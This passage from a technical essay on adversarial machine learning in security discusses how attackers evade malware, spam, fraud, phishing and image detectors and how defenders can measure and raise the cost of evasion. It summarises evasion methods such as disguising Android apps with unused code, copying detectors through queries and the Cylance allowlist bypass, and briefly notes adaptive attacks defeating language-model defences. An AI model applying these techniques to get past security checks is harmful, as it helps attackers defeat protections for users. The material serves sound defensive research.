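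Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out the difference formally. Let z be a real object, such as an app, and let φ(z) = x be its list of numbers. An attack on the numbers alone looks for a change δ such that the detector passes x + δ. The attacker then has to produce a real object with those numbers, and there may be no way to do so. A usable object has to meet four conditions:

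- The attacker can actually make the changes.
- The object still does what it did before.
- It looks plausible to a person who inspects it.
- It survives routine cleaning, such as the removal of unused code.

An Android app must declare the permissions it uses. Li, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* that deleting a declaration to look less suspicious would make the app fail. Changing a real app also has side effects, because adding one component usually brings in others that it depends on. The result is x + δ + η, where x is the original app, δ is the intended change, and η is the side effects, which may strengthen or weaken the disguise.

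Pierazzi and colleagues prove that if no permitted change to the numbers a detector computes from an object gets past the detector, no real object will either. The proof depends on the defender having correctly listed what attackers can change, and Li and colleagues say the need to know this is one reason effective defences are hard to design. A change to the numbers that gets past the detector may be impossible to make in a real object, so tests on the numbers alone can make a detector look easier to evade than it is.

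That gap gave DREBIN little protection. Pierazzi and colleagues collected about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malware, and built software that disguised malicious apps by adding code from legitimate ones. They also tested a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its reliance over more signals, so that an attacker has to change more of them. Before any disguise, the ordinary detector caught 90% of 5,952 malicious test apps and the hardened one caught 69%. For both detectors, the software then disguised every app that had been caught, and all of the disguised versions got through. Disguising an app took a few minutes on average.

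The attacker in this experiment knew everything about the detector, and the success rate excludes apps on which the attack software crashed. Even so, the hardened detector stopped catching about a fifth of the malware in order to make attackers change more signals, and the attack software made the extra changes automatically. The number of signals an attacker has to change is a poor measure of how hard evasion is if each change takes almost no effort.

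The added code never ran, so the disguised apps behaved as they had before. A detector that monitored running apps should therefore have had the same evidence against them. DREBIN examined what the apps contained, which is easy to add to. Defenders can find some of these weak signals by checking which ones routine cleaning would remove. Pierazzi and colleagues mention malicious-PDF detectors that had come to rely on whether a file contained fonts, which an attacker can easily change.

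### Building unequal costs into decision trees

Once a defender has ranked the signals, they can use the ranking to train the detector. Chen and colleagues did this for decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a link passes through more than three countries, and a tree ensemble combines the results of many trees. Security companies and researchers often use ensembles to detect malware, phishing and fraud.

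Ordinary training builds a tree one test at a time. For each test, it chooses the signal j and threshold t that best separate harmful items from legitimate ones. Let s be a score for how mixed a group of items is. Training looks for the largest value of

s(all items) − s(left group, right group)

The cost-aware method assumes that an attacker will interfere. The defender specifies how far an attacker could move each signal, so that a value x could become anything from x − l to x + h. The two limits can differ, and both are small for expensive signals. Training then looks for the largest value of

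s(all items) − max s(left group, right group)

where the maximum covers the ways in which items close enough to the threshold could end up on either side of it. Checking every combination would take too long, so the method takes these items one at a time and puts each on the side that makes the test look worse.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with six items. The ordinary threshold classifies all six correctly, but an attacker can push two across it, leaving four correct. Another threshold classifies only five correctly, but the attacker can't push any item across it, so it still classifies five correctly under attack.

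They tested the method with 25 signals on about 423,000 tweets containing links, 44% of them malicious. They rated the cost of raising and lowering each signal as negligible, low, medium or high. Hashtags, for instance, are free to remove. The total distance between the servers that a link passes through is expensive to shorten, because spammers use whatever hijacked or rented machines they can get around the world.

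In the table, "reach" is how far an attacker could move a signal under the assumptions used in training, as a share of the signal's largest value. The last column gives the average minimum cost of a successful evasion, as a multiple of that cost with ordinary training.

| Training method | Accuracy | Legitimate links flagged | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 1 |
| Equal reach of 3% for all signals | 96.59% | 5.49% | 8.0 |
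| Equal reach of 10% for all signals | 91.89% | 11.96% | 15.6 |
| Unequal reach: 8%, 4%, 2% and 0% | 98.24% | 2.05% | 9.9 |
| Unequal reach: 12%, 6%, 3% and 0% | 96.54% | 4.09% | 10.6 |
| Unequal reach: 32%, 16%, 8% and 0% | 93.85% | 9.62% | 3.4 |

Chen and colleagues report the 10.6-fold increase as their main result, but the smaller unequal reach looks like a better choice because it raised the attacker's cost almost as much with half the false positives. Out of 10,000 legitimate links, it would flag 205, compared with 409 for the model with the 10.6-fold increase and 89 for the ordinary model. Equal reach could raise the attacker's cost further, but with many more false positives. A reach of 5% raised the cost 13.3-fold and flagged about one legitimate link in fourteen, and a reach of 10% flagged nearly one in eight. Among the three unequal settings in the table, the one that assumed the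 most powerful attacker did worst on every measure, so the defender has to try several settings.

Costs here are in relative units, not dollars. One unit is the cost of moving a signal with negligible cost across its entire range. Evading the ordinary model cost 0.010 units, about the same as moving one such signal by 1% of its range. Evading the best model cost 0.106 units, about ten times as much, but that may still be trivial. Chen and colleagues also changed only the signal values and did not build a spam campaign that matched them.

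### Matching the attacker's budget to the prize

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, put costs in dollars. They study tabular data, in which each item is a row of entries such as an amount, a date and a type of device. For an item x with the correct label y, an attacker with budget B looks for the altered version x′ on which the model errs most. Training chooses the model's parameters, θ, to make that worst error as small as possible:

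minimise over θ the maximum over x′ of error(θ, x′, y), where cost(x, x′) ≤ B

A fixed budget is unrealistic, though, because nobody would spend $30 to disguise a $15 fraud. Kireev and colleagues therefore also consider an attacker who wants a profit of at least m from each success. This attacker will spend up to the gain minus m, so the budget is different for each item:

B(x) = gain(x) − m

Training against this attacker protects a $2,000 payment against much more expensive disguises than it does a $200 one.

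One of their datasets has about 600,000 card payments, some of them fraudulent. They assumed that a fraudster could change the type of device for 10 cents, the email provider for 20 cents and the payment card for about $20. Making all three changes would cost about $20.30, so a fraudster who stood to gain more than that could still profit. Nearly every attempt against an undefended neural network succeeded, with an average profit of $125.

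Training for a fixed budget worked when the defender's estimate of the budget was about right. When the defender assumed $10 and the attacker was willing to spend $1,000, the attacker made a large profit. On another dataset, of 300,000 home-loan applications, training for a budget of $4,000 raised the attacker's profit in some cases. Training against the profit-seeking attacker did better. On the loan data, it cut the attacker's success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy, even though it protected only against attackers who wanted at least $1 million from each success. Kireev and colleagues recommend this method when the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants.

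The defender needs only a lower limit on the attacker's costs, because a model that withstands cheap changes will also withstand expensive ones. But Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends heavily on guesses about the attacker's aims, budget and gains.

A much simpler defence is to delete every signal that the attacker can change. The table shows the accuracy that this costs.

| Task | All signals | Only signals the attacker can't change | Guessing |
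|---|---|---|---|
| Finding bots on Twitter | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Finding fraudulent payments | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Predicting which loans will go unpaid | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

Any defender can easily test deleting the changeable signals before trying more elaborate training. On Twitter, these signals included account age, likes and retweets, all of which an attacker can buy, and leaving them out barely hurt detection. For payments, training against an attacker with a fixed budget of $30 did worse than deletion, which isn't surprising, since $30 pays for all three changes.

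### Objections to relying on expensive signals

The loan result shows that the signals left after removing the easily changed ones may be too weak. A detector that is 55.6% accurate when guessing gets 50.1% is hard to manipulate but offers little protection. The defender can instead keep the easily changed signals and limit how they affect the score. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work on malware detectors in which raising the value of a signal can never make a file look safer. The Android attack only added material, so it couldn't have lowered the score of a detector built that way. But such a detector can't count legitimate-looking features in an app's favour, so it may flag more legitimate apps. Blocklists of known files are also useful as a separate check. Bianco calls hashes the most accurate clue available, and they still catch attackers who reuse files unchanged.

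Signals that are expensive to change can also be slow. Friends can report a message only after receiving it, and in tests by Bridges and colleagues, a commercial tool that runs each file took 17 minutes on average to raise an alert. A late signal is most useful when the attacker has to keep something for a long time to recover its cost. Stein and colleagues point out that a fake account's value depends on everything it does in its lifetime, so finding it early reduces what an attacker can sensibly spend on making it, even if it has already sent some messages. To stop a single large theft, the defender needs a signal that is available beforehand.

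Honest people may also find these signals hard to change. A new user has a young account, and a traveller logs in from an unfamiliar address. A good signal is hard for attackers to fake but doesn't burden nearly everyone else. The defender needs to check false positives separately for newcomers and travellers, because an average can hide them. A milder response also helps. For example, Facebook could ask for further proof of identity instead of blocking an action. But such challenges aren't reliable by themselves, because the Koobface malware tricked the owners of infected computers into solving them and passed about as often as real users do.

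The most serious objection is that an expensive signal becomes cheap to change once someone sells a way around it, as happened when Facebook's attackers turned to botnets and proxies. Pierazzi and colleagues consider "adversarial-malware as a service" a realistic threat because their own software needed only minutes per app. If one developer sells such a tool to a thousand customers, each pays a small share of the retooling cost.

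When a market appears, how much value a signal loses depends on what the sellers supply. Others can copy a technique or program for almost nothing, so a signal that attackers can evade with new knowledge alone may lose its value quickly. This applies even to the top of Bianco's pyramid, since an intruder who has learned a new way of working can teach it to others. But an attacker has to buy another payment card or old account each time the defender blocks one, so signals that depend on them keep raising the cost of each attempt, though only by the market price, which may fall. Needing a $20 card makes a $15 fraud unprofitable but not a $2,000 one. The defender therefore has to revise the ranking of signals whenever a new service appears, and some will move down even though the detector hasn't changed.

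## Measuring the cost of evasion before deployment

Ranking the signals gives a defender a guess at what evasion will cost. To check it before release, the defender can pay people to get past the detector and record how much money and time they spend. This produces estimates of the retooling cost and time, which the earlier calculation assumed.

### Stating what the attacker knows and wants

The testers need a threat model, which describes the attacker they are imitating. It usually covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). An evasion succeeds only if the attack still does its harm, so a phishing page that gets through only because it no longer asks for a password doesn't count.

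Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the detector works. The defender may keep a small secret, as long as it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out from the detector's answers. A detector that withstands fully informed testers will withstand less informed ones too, but the reverse isn't true.

Tests by fully informed testers give only a lower limit on the cost of evasion, because a real attacker may have to work to get information that the testers were given. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, examine a published attack on software that looks for improper access to patients' records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who knows about 30% of a week's access log, or some 24,700 entries. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 entries. A test that supplies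 the log entries leaves out the work of collecting them, which is probably the hardest part of the attack.

If the budget allows, a defender should run the test twice, once with testers who have every detail of the detector and once with testers who have only what an outsider could find out. The difference in the cost of evasion between the two groups roughly measures how much protection would be lost if the details leaked.

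### Letting the testers adapt

Replaying old attacks only remeasures a detector's accuracy on them. Even the best existing attack software is a poor test at its default settings, because its makers tuned it against earlier defences. Carlini and colleagues consider a test "of very limited utility" if the testers don't adapt it to the particular defence.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) shows how misleading such tests can be. Attack software often computes a gradient, which indicates how each small change to an input would alter the classifier's answer. Of nine defences for image classifiers that a leading conference had accepted that year, seven worked by disrupting this calculation. Attacks designed around each defence defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues,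 2025) reports a similar result for language models. Attacks adapted to 12 published defences got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although attackers' success rates had been near zero in most of the original evaluations.

People who have just built a detector tend to test it poorly, because after so much effort they can easily believe that it works. An independent team that earns a bonus for each successful evasion has more reason to persist. If the defender changes the detector after the test, the testers have to try again with the new version.

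### Logging the work and pricing it

Testers should log all the hours they work, including those spent on ideas that fail, since a real attacker has to spend that time too. They should also record the number of queries they make (items sent to the detector to see its response), the number of accounts the defender blocks, and the computing they use. Checking that a disguised item still works can use much of that computing. In *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017), each check took about 45 seconds, so 20,000 checks would occupy one computer for about 250 hours.

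The defender then puts a price on each entry. Here is an invented log, in which the price of a query includes the computing:

| Entry | Amount | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers' time | 40 hours | $60 an hour | $2,400 |
| Queries | 20,000 | 1 cent each | $200 |
| Lost accounts | 50 | $1 each | $50 |
| Total | | | $2,650 |

Labour is 91% of the total, so the result depends mainly on the wage. If attackers work for $15 an hour, the total falls to $850. The defender should publish the hours and counts along with the dollar figure so others can apply different prices.

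Over 100,000 attempts, $2,650 comes to 2.65 cents per attempt. If the defender blocks the method after 24,000 attempts, as in the earlier example, it comes to 11 cents. The attacker in that example earned $270 an hour, so they would need about ten hours to recover the money. But if 50 buyers split the cost, each pays $53 and recovers it in about 12 minutes at the same rate.

Blocked accounts need their own line because a query that the detector flags can cost the attacker much more than one that it passes. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, write the cost as

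(all queries × basic cost) + (flagged queries × cost of being flagged)

One study compared two methods of evading a commercial detector of sexual images. For a typical picture, the first method needed 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172, and the second needed 311, of which it flagged 79. Under Facebook's published rules, an account can't post for a day after seven violations. An attacker who switched to a new account after every seven flagged queries would need 25 accounts for the first method and 12 for the second. At the prices in the invented log, the second method would cost less despite needing more queries, at about $15 against $27.

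The numbers of accounts are estimates, since the detector that Debenedetti and colleagues tested didn't suspend anyone. The attacker would also have to pay for each new picture, rather than once for retooling.

### Reporting the spread of costs

A success rate means little without the amount that the testers spent to achieve it. The cost also differs from item to item, so a single average can hide many cheap evasions. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, calculate the lowest cost of evasion for each phishing site that a detector catches. They then report the share of sites that are still caught at each attacker budget B:

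S(B) = share of caught sites whose lowest evasion cost is greater than B

Allagan and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on a public collection of 11,055 websites, each described by 30 signals. The classifiers judged between 93% and 97% of the held-out sites correctly. The researchers measured the effort of evasion in units, counting one unit for a change that a phisher can make within a day and four for a change that takes weeks. They chose this scale because most phishing campaigns last less than three days. For 300 phishing sites that all four classifiers had caught, their software searched for the set of changes that would get each site through with the least effort.

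The median cost was two units for all four classifiers, and most of the changes affected the same three low-cost signals. Allagan and colleagues explain that a better classifier may not help, because if half of the caught sites can get through after one change at the lowest available cost, the median can't exceed that cost, whatever the classifier. To raise the median, the defender has to remove the low-cost signals or make them harder to change.

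The median cost of evasion can also stay the same when a detector improves. When Allagan and colleagues kept mostly the signals that take weeks to change and assumed that phishers couldn't make some of the changes at all, 17% to 19% of the sites had no affordable way past the tree-based classifiers, but the median cost for the other sites stayed the same. Like Chen and colleagues, they changed only the signals' values and built no working phishing site.

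Defenders can report the results of human testers in the same way. Suppose ten testers each have a budget of $5,000. Seven succeed after spending $300, $400, $700, $900, $1,500, $2,650 and $4,000, and the other three run out of money.

| Attacker's budget | Testers still blocked |
|---|---|
| $500 | 80% |
| $1,000 | 60% |
| $3,000 | 40% |
| $5,000 | 30% |

The median cost among the seven successful testers is $900, but that leaves out the three who spent $5,000 and failed. Including them puts the median between $1,500 and $2,650. The defender needs every result in the table if attackers work alone, but the $300 result is a better guide if attackers sell methods to each other, because whoever finds that method can supply everyone else.

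### The dispute over test budgets

Researchers disagree about whether a test should limit the attacker's resources. Athalye and colleagues write that "it is not meaningful to restrict the computational power of an adversary artificially". They don't consider a defence that takes ten seconds to defeat any more robust than one that takes one second.

Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts an hour, each taking ten seconds of computing and earning 27 cents. That keeps just under three computers busy. If each computer costs $1 an hour, the computing adds about 0.3 cents to the cost of an attempt. Defenders can misjudge how much computing an attack needs. The designers of one defence had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues found a way round the difficulty and cut the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

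Nasr and colleagues also give their attackers a large amount of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can defeat in 24 hours doesn't offer the kind of security that good encryption does. That is true, but a spam filter can be useful without that level of security. If the cluster cost $10,000 a day to rent, the attacker who earns $6,480 a day would lose money, unless the result could be used for more than a day or shared.

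Eykholt and colleagues object that unlimited tests treat a model as if it stood alone. A deployed model is a small part of a system that may also monitor its users, and an attacker who sends thousands of odd queries is easy to notice. They argue that such tests have pushed researchers towards defences built into the model. All 31 evasion defences in one widely available software library either retrain the model or filter its inputs.

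Debenedetti and colleagues likewise stopped each attack after 1,000 flagged queries per picture, because more would probably not be viable against any system that monitors queries. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that network intrusion detectors aren't designed to answer outsiders' queries at all.

Much of the disagreement goes away once the test treats computing and queries separately. The defender can't limit the computing attackers do on their own machines, so a cap on it is artificial unless it reflects what the attack is worth. The defender can count and refuse queries to its own system, so a test can fairly limit them, but only as much as the live system does. If the system allows 100 queries per account and an attacker can buy 50 accounts, the testers should get 5,000 queries.

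Even then, the defender also needs the result for unlimited queries, because an attacker who gets a copy of the detector can query it in private as often as they like.

### What attackers do in practice

A test based on the attack methods that researchers study may measure the wrong cost if real attackers rarely use those methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no real incident in which an attacker had used gradients.

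Researchers obtained data from a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, about 9,000 pages scored so close to the detector's threshold that experts had to examine them by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. Among a small number of the others, they found tricks that have been widely known for decades and still worked.

This doesn't rule out more sophisticated attacks. The sample contained only pages with borderline scores, so it would have missed any page disguised well enough for the detector to pass it confidently. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove their claim. The 2026 paper on network intrusion makes the same point about its field, but it relies on their work and adds no new cases.

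CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* describes a contest, run by the company, in which nine participants tried to get phishing pages past several detection models. The maximum score was 70 points, which took at least 70 queries, and ties went to whoever had used the fewest queries. In the organisers' own testing, a perfect score had taken a few days of intense effort.

The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last among the leading teams. The third-place team used 608 queries and submitted first. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. At one cent each, the third-place team's extra 288 queries would cost $2.88, which is less than three minutes' pay at $60 an hour. An attacker who spent more time to save queries would usually be worse off, unless the extra queries also led to lost accounts. However, the submission dates don't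 show how many hours either team worked, so the contest results can't be used to estimate the cost of evasion.

Researchers rarely record how many hours evasion takes. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none measured the human effort.

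The findings of Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that testers should attack the whole system, because getting past one model may achieve nothing. Facebook's spam detector, for example, has four layers, some of which don't use machine learning, and the first layers stop most attacks. The testers should include domain experts, such as former fraud investigators, as well as machine-learning specialists. Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common.

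### How the measurement can mislead

Weak testers make a detector look more expensive to evade than it is, and giving them a larger budget doesn't necessarily fix this. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), a larger search made an automated attack more successful only up to a point. If the testers' success rate stops rising after 40 hours, their method may have reached its limit while the detector still has weaknesses. One check is to have the same testers attack an older detector that real attackers are known to have beaten. If they can't beat it, their result on the new detector is little evidence that it is hard to evade.

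Athalye and colleagues suggest another check: removing the limit on how much testers can change an item. Any classifier should then fail every time, and if it doesn't, the attack isn't working properly. For a spam filter, this means dropping the requirement that the message still sells something.

The cost of the first successful evasion can overstate the cost of later ones, because the testers learn about the detector as they go. Suppose the first evasion costs $2,650 and, after the defender blocks it, the second costs $500. Each evasion earns the attacker $1,620 before the defender blocks it, normally within six hours. The attack looks unprofitable if testing stops at the first evasion, but the second makes a profit of $1,120, which more than recovers the initial loss. The defender should therefore block each method the testers find and let them continue for several rounds.

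The cost of the first success can also underestimate the cost of a sustained attack, since a spam campaign needs many messages to get through. In a comment that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, Konstantin Berlin, head of the AI group at the security company Sophos, says that the expensive part is building a tool that can produce varied attacks with no obvious marks in common. A better target for testers would be 1,000 working items, most of which still get through a week later.

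Even an accurate measurement of the cost of evasion can mislead if the method can be reused, as in the case of the 50 buyers. Testers can check how reusable each successful method is by trying it on items they haven't seen and giving it to a colleague without special knowledge. If the colleague can use it within an hour, the defender should expect people to sell it.

Automation may make evasion cheaper after the test. Wages made up $2,400 of the $2,650, and software that did the testers' work in four hours would cut them to $240. If the software were less careful than a person and used three times as many queries and accounts, those would cost $750, bringing the total to $990. The defender can't stop attackers from automating their work, so the labour estimate is the most likely to become outdated. The cost of queries and accounts, which would make up three-quarters of the total after automation,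 depends on how freely the system answers queries and how quickly it blocks the accounts that send them.

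## Limiting what attackers learn by probing the detector

An attacker can rework an attack much more easily if they can test any item on the detector, as often as they like, unnoticed. They can keep changing the item until it passes, or record the detector's outputs on thousands of items, train a copy on them and look for weaknesses in the copy. Either way, they launch the real attack only once they know it works, so the defender gets no failed attempts to learn from.

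Lowd and Meek showed that an attacker who can send queries can efficiently copy a linear detector, which adds up a weight for each signal. Copying is hard for detectors in general, and without queries it can be computationally intractable.

The defender is worst off when the attacker has a private copy of the detector. In the invented test in the previous section, automation cut the cost of evasion to $990, of which $750 paid for queries and lost accounts. With a private copy, the attacker loses no accounts and each query uses only computing time, so the total might not be far above the remaining $240.

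Selling a detector to the public lets attackers probe it. Raff and colleagues describe how outsiders took apart an antivirus product from Cylance and found a list it used to avoid flagging legitimate software. When they added material from the list to malicious files, the product classified the files as harmless. The outsiders told Cylance, and criminals may never have used the method. Raff and colleagues note that the attack was possible because the product was available to home users, and so to anyone.

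### Flake's argument for keeping the classifier private

In the mailing-list discussion that Kolesnikov also joined, the security researcher Halvar Flake (2014) expected simple machine learning to bring big gains at first, because attackers had so far had to adapt only to antivirus signatures and blocked domain names. After that, he thought, success would depend mainly on the defender not "becoming an oracle", meaning a system that answers any query an attacker sends it. He added that avoiding this often conflicts with commercial success, and that perhaps "the only good, long-term ML-based defense is one that can't be bought".

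William Kupersanin replied that a learned detector forces even adaptive attackers to operate in a smaller space, and that he would count anything that shifts costs to the adversary as a great success. Flake agreed that costs would shift, but predicted that they would stay shifted only if attackers couldn't access the classifier.

Flake offered no data, but later experiments support part of his argument. Raff and colleagues cite a study in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. A detector that anyone can buy may still be useful, and the commercial machine-learning tools that Bridges and colleagues tested are an example. However, they tested the tools at one point in time, and Flake was writing about the long term.

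A defender who can't keep the detector entirely private can make each answer less informative or harder to get. Every such measure also burdens legitimate users or the defender.

### Hiding the response

Facebook let a suspected phishing account keep seeing its own messages but hid them from everyone else, including the intended victim. Stein and colleagues describe this as a way to lengthen the Defense phase. It also defeats a simple "canary", a test message an attacker sends to check whether an attack still works.

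We can estimate the value of hiding blocks from the attacker using detector A from the earlier example, which the attacker can get past for $200 and two hours' work. Suppose the attacker takes ten hours to realise that nobody is receiving the messages. Sending costs $30 an hour, so the attacker wastes $300, and the round lengthens from 26 hours to 36. The attacker's profit falls from $242 to $166 an hour, and successes fall from 554 to 400 an hour, without any improvement to the model.

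Ten hours may be optimistic, though, because an attacker can message a second account of their own to check whether the message arrives, and one who counts stolen passwords will notice when they stop coming in. Delaying a ban similarly hides what the defender knows.

Hidden responses harm people whom the detector flags by mistake. If a message goes into a spam folder, the recipient may still find it. Someone whose messages silently reach nobody may think that their friends are ignoring them, and can't appeal a decision they don't know about. The defender also loses complaints from wrongly blocked users, which can help identify false positives. Hidden responses therefore suit cases in which the detector is very confident, and the defender should review these cases soon afterwards.

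### Returning less information

A detector that returns a score reveals more than one that returns only "blocked" or "allowed", because an attacker can tell from the score whether a change helped even when the item is still blocked. In one case that Raff and colleagues review, outsiders built an imitation of the spam filter run by Proofpoint, an email security company, from information that Proofpoint placed in the messages it processed. They then used the imitation to get past the real filter. Other parts of Proofpoint's system, which they hadn't attacked, were still working.

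Removing the score raises the number of queries an attacker needs, but by an uncertain amount. One well-known attack on image classifiers estimates each missing score by asking for the labels of many similar pictures, 50 by default. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) found in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that the attack still worked reasonably well with two. A defender who assumed a fifty-fold increase in queries would have overestimated the increase by a factor of 25.

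Legitimate customers may need the detector's score. An analyst with 500 alerts and time to review 50 wants to see the worst first. A company could show scores to its analysts in a separate tool and leave them out of any output outsiders can read, but this is harder if it sells the detector to thousands of organisations, any of which might be a front for an attacker.

Some answers can't be withheld at all. A spammer can open a mailbox with the same provider and see which messages arrive.

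### Query limits and accounts

Many services already limit how fast a customer can send queries, but usually to protect their computers from overload. At the time of the 2019 study, Google's image-recognition service accepted 1,800 queries a minute from each user. At that rate, one attack in the study, which needed about 14,700 queries, would have taken about eight minutes.

A stricter query limit slows the attacker only if new accounts are hard to get. Stein and colleagues report that attackers on Facebook created fake accounts in parallel to get around limits on each account. If a service allowed 100 queries per account per day and the attacker had 50 accounts, 20,000 queries would take four days. With 1,000 accounts, they would take a few hours at most. The limit is more useful if an account requires a payment card or a phone number, but this also turns away honest people who don't have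 one or don't want to give it. The limit also hinders legitimate heavy users, such as a photo library that wants to check a million pictures, so the defender may have to grant exceptions, which attackers will try to obtain.

### Recognising a series of related queries

An attacker who is adjusting one picture sends many versions of it, while an ordinary customer usually sends unrelated pictures. Chen, Carlini and Wagner built a detector that looks for this difference. It works as follows:

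1. The service keeps each user's recent queries, after a neural network has converted each picture into 256 numbers, chosen so that pictures that look alike get similar numbers.
2. When a new picture arrives, the service finds the 50 most similar pictures in that user's history and averages their distances from the new one.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the service cancels the account and clears its history.

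The detector was tested on a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photographs, with its threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures. Two existing attacks still succeeded every time, but the detector flagged them an average of 288 and 6,377 times for each altered picture. Since an attacker loses an account with each flag, even the attack flagged less often would have needed nearly 300 accounts per picture.

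The researchers tried to beat their own detector by disguising the queries so they no longer resembled each other. Their most effective version succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 flags. They also considered an attacker with a single account who somehow knew which query would trigger a flag and, before sending it, sent enough unrelated pictures to push the earlier queries out of the history. If the service kept the last 10,000 queries, this would take about 970,000 queries per altered picture.

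| Attacker's approach | Approximate cost of one altered picture |
|---|---|
| No detection of related queries | $20 |
| Buys a new account after each flag, at $1 each | $117 |
| Buys a new account after each flag, at $10 each | $990 |
| Keeps one account and avoids every flag | $1,455 |

The first and last rows follow the paper's estimates, at the $1.50 per 1,000 queries that Google then charged, and the middle rows add the price of 97 accounts. Buying accounts is cheaper unless they cost more than about $15 each, so the attacker would spend the paper's headline figure of about $1,500 only where accounts are expensive. The defender can easily afford the storage, since keeping 10,000 queries would cost less than a tenth of a cent per user per month.

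False positives are more of a problem. At a rate of 0.1%, an honest customer who sent 10,000 pictures would trigger about ten flags, and each flag would cancel an account. Chen, Carlini and Wagner accept that a real service may need a lower rate. The method also can't detect an attacker who prepares the picture on a similar model elsewhere and sends it once, and it fails if the attacker obtains the model.

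*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) computes a short fingerprint of every picture and compares it with the fingerprints of all recent queries from all users. The service refuses to answer when a picture matches an earlier one too closely, however many accounts the attacker uses. Against five kinds of attack, Blacklight usually raised its first flag within two to six queries. Rejecting every flagged query cut the success of persistent attackers to zero.

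Li, Shan and colleagues compared Blacklight with the 2019 detector, which caught under 2% of the queries in an attack and left persistent attackers with success rates of 78% to 100%. The 2% is mostly due to the 2019 detector's design. It needs 50 earlier queries before it can flag anything and clears the history after each flag, so it can flag at most about one query in 51. It works much like a limit of 50 related queries per account, so it depends on the price of an account in a way that Blacklight doesn't.

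Blacklight seemed to withstand attackers who knew about it, but later work found that attackers can adapt their queries to this kind of defence and that it isn't enough by itself. Researchers are still trying to improve such defences. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) assumes that attackers may mix their queries with harmless ones or spread them over several accounts, so that the defender sees only some of the attack queries.

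Both systems were built for images, where honest users rarely send near-copies, but an email newsletter goes out as thousands of nearly identical messages. Skilled attackers may also need too few queries to be detected this way. The winners of the phishing contest described earlier used 320 queries to score 70 points, or fewer than five per point, so a detector that triggers only after 50 similar queries would probably have missed them.

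### Giving customers different models

If every customer has the same detector, an attacker who gets past one copy gets past all of them. In *Defeating Machine Learning*, a 2015 talk at the Black Hat security conference, Klein and Peters demonstrated this problem and a possible solution. They imagined an attacker who had copies of an antivirus product and a learned detector and couldn't take them apart, but could disguise a malicious program in different ways until it passed.

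Klein and Peters proposed retraining the model at each customer's site. The base model learned from 20,000 legitimate and 20,000 malicious files. The customer's analysts then corrected its mistakes, and the corrected files went into the training data. In the main experiment, Klein and Peters added 1,000 of these corrected files, all legitimate, and repeated this with ten random selections.

| | Base model | Average of ten retrained models |
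|---|---|---|
| Legitimate local files flagged | 100% | 6.7% |
| Legitimate laboratory files flagged | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Malicious laboratory files missed | 3.3% | 3.2% |

The figure is 100% because the local files were the base model's own mistakes. On the laboratory files, the retrained models were about as accurate as the base model but made different errors. On average, a retrained model shared 46% of its errors with the base model, and any two retrained models shared 46%, give or take three points. In the live demonstration, Klein and Peters tested malware that had got past the base model on four retrained ones, and they presented the result as a defence through diversity.

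If 46% were also the chance that a disguised program that passes one model passes another, the attacker's success rate in the earlier example would fall from 60% to about 28%. Earnings would drop from $270 to $108 an hour, and the time to recover detector B's $5,000 retooling cost would rise from about 18 hours to 46. Detector A's $200 would still take less than two hours to recover. Giving customers different models would therefore make evasion usefully harder if the detector is already expensive to evade, but would do little if it is cheap to evade.

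But the 46% comes from ordinary files that the models happened to misjudge. An attacker chooses a disguise on purpose, and may find one that exploits a weakness shared by all the models. A demonstration with one antivirus product, one base model and four variants can't show how often that happens. It also can't show how an attacker would respond to learning that the models differ, for example by buying several copies and searching for a disguise that passes all of them. Klein and Peters recorded no hours or costs, so they give no estimate of how much harder that search would be. They also worked for a security company, BluVector, and urged customers to ask their vendors about this approach.

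Vendors hadn't given each customer a different model because doing so is logistically difficult and costs money, and because they see it as risky. A vendor with one model can test an update once, but with a thousand models it has a thousand sets of false positives to support. Retraining at the customer's site also relies on analysts labelling files correctly. If an intruder's program is already on the network and an analyst marks it as a false alarm, the local model learns to accept it.

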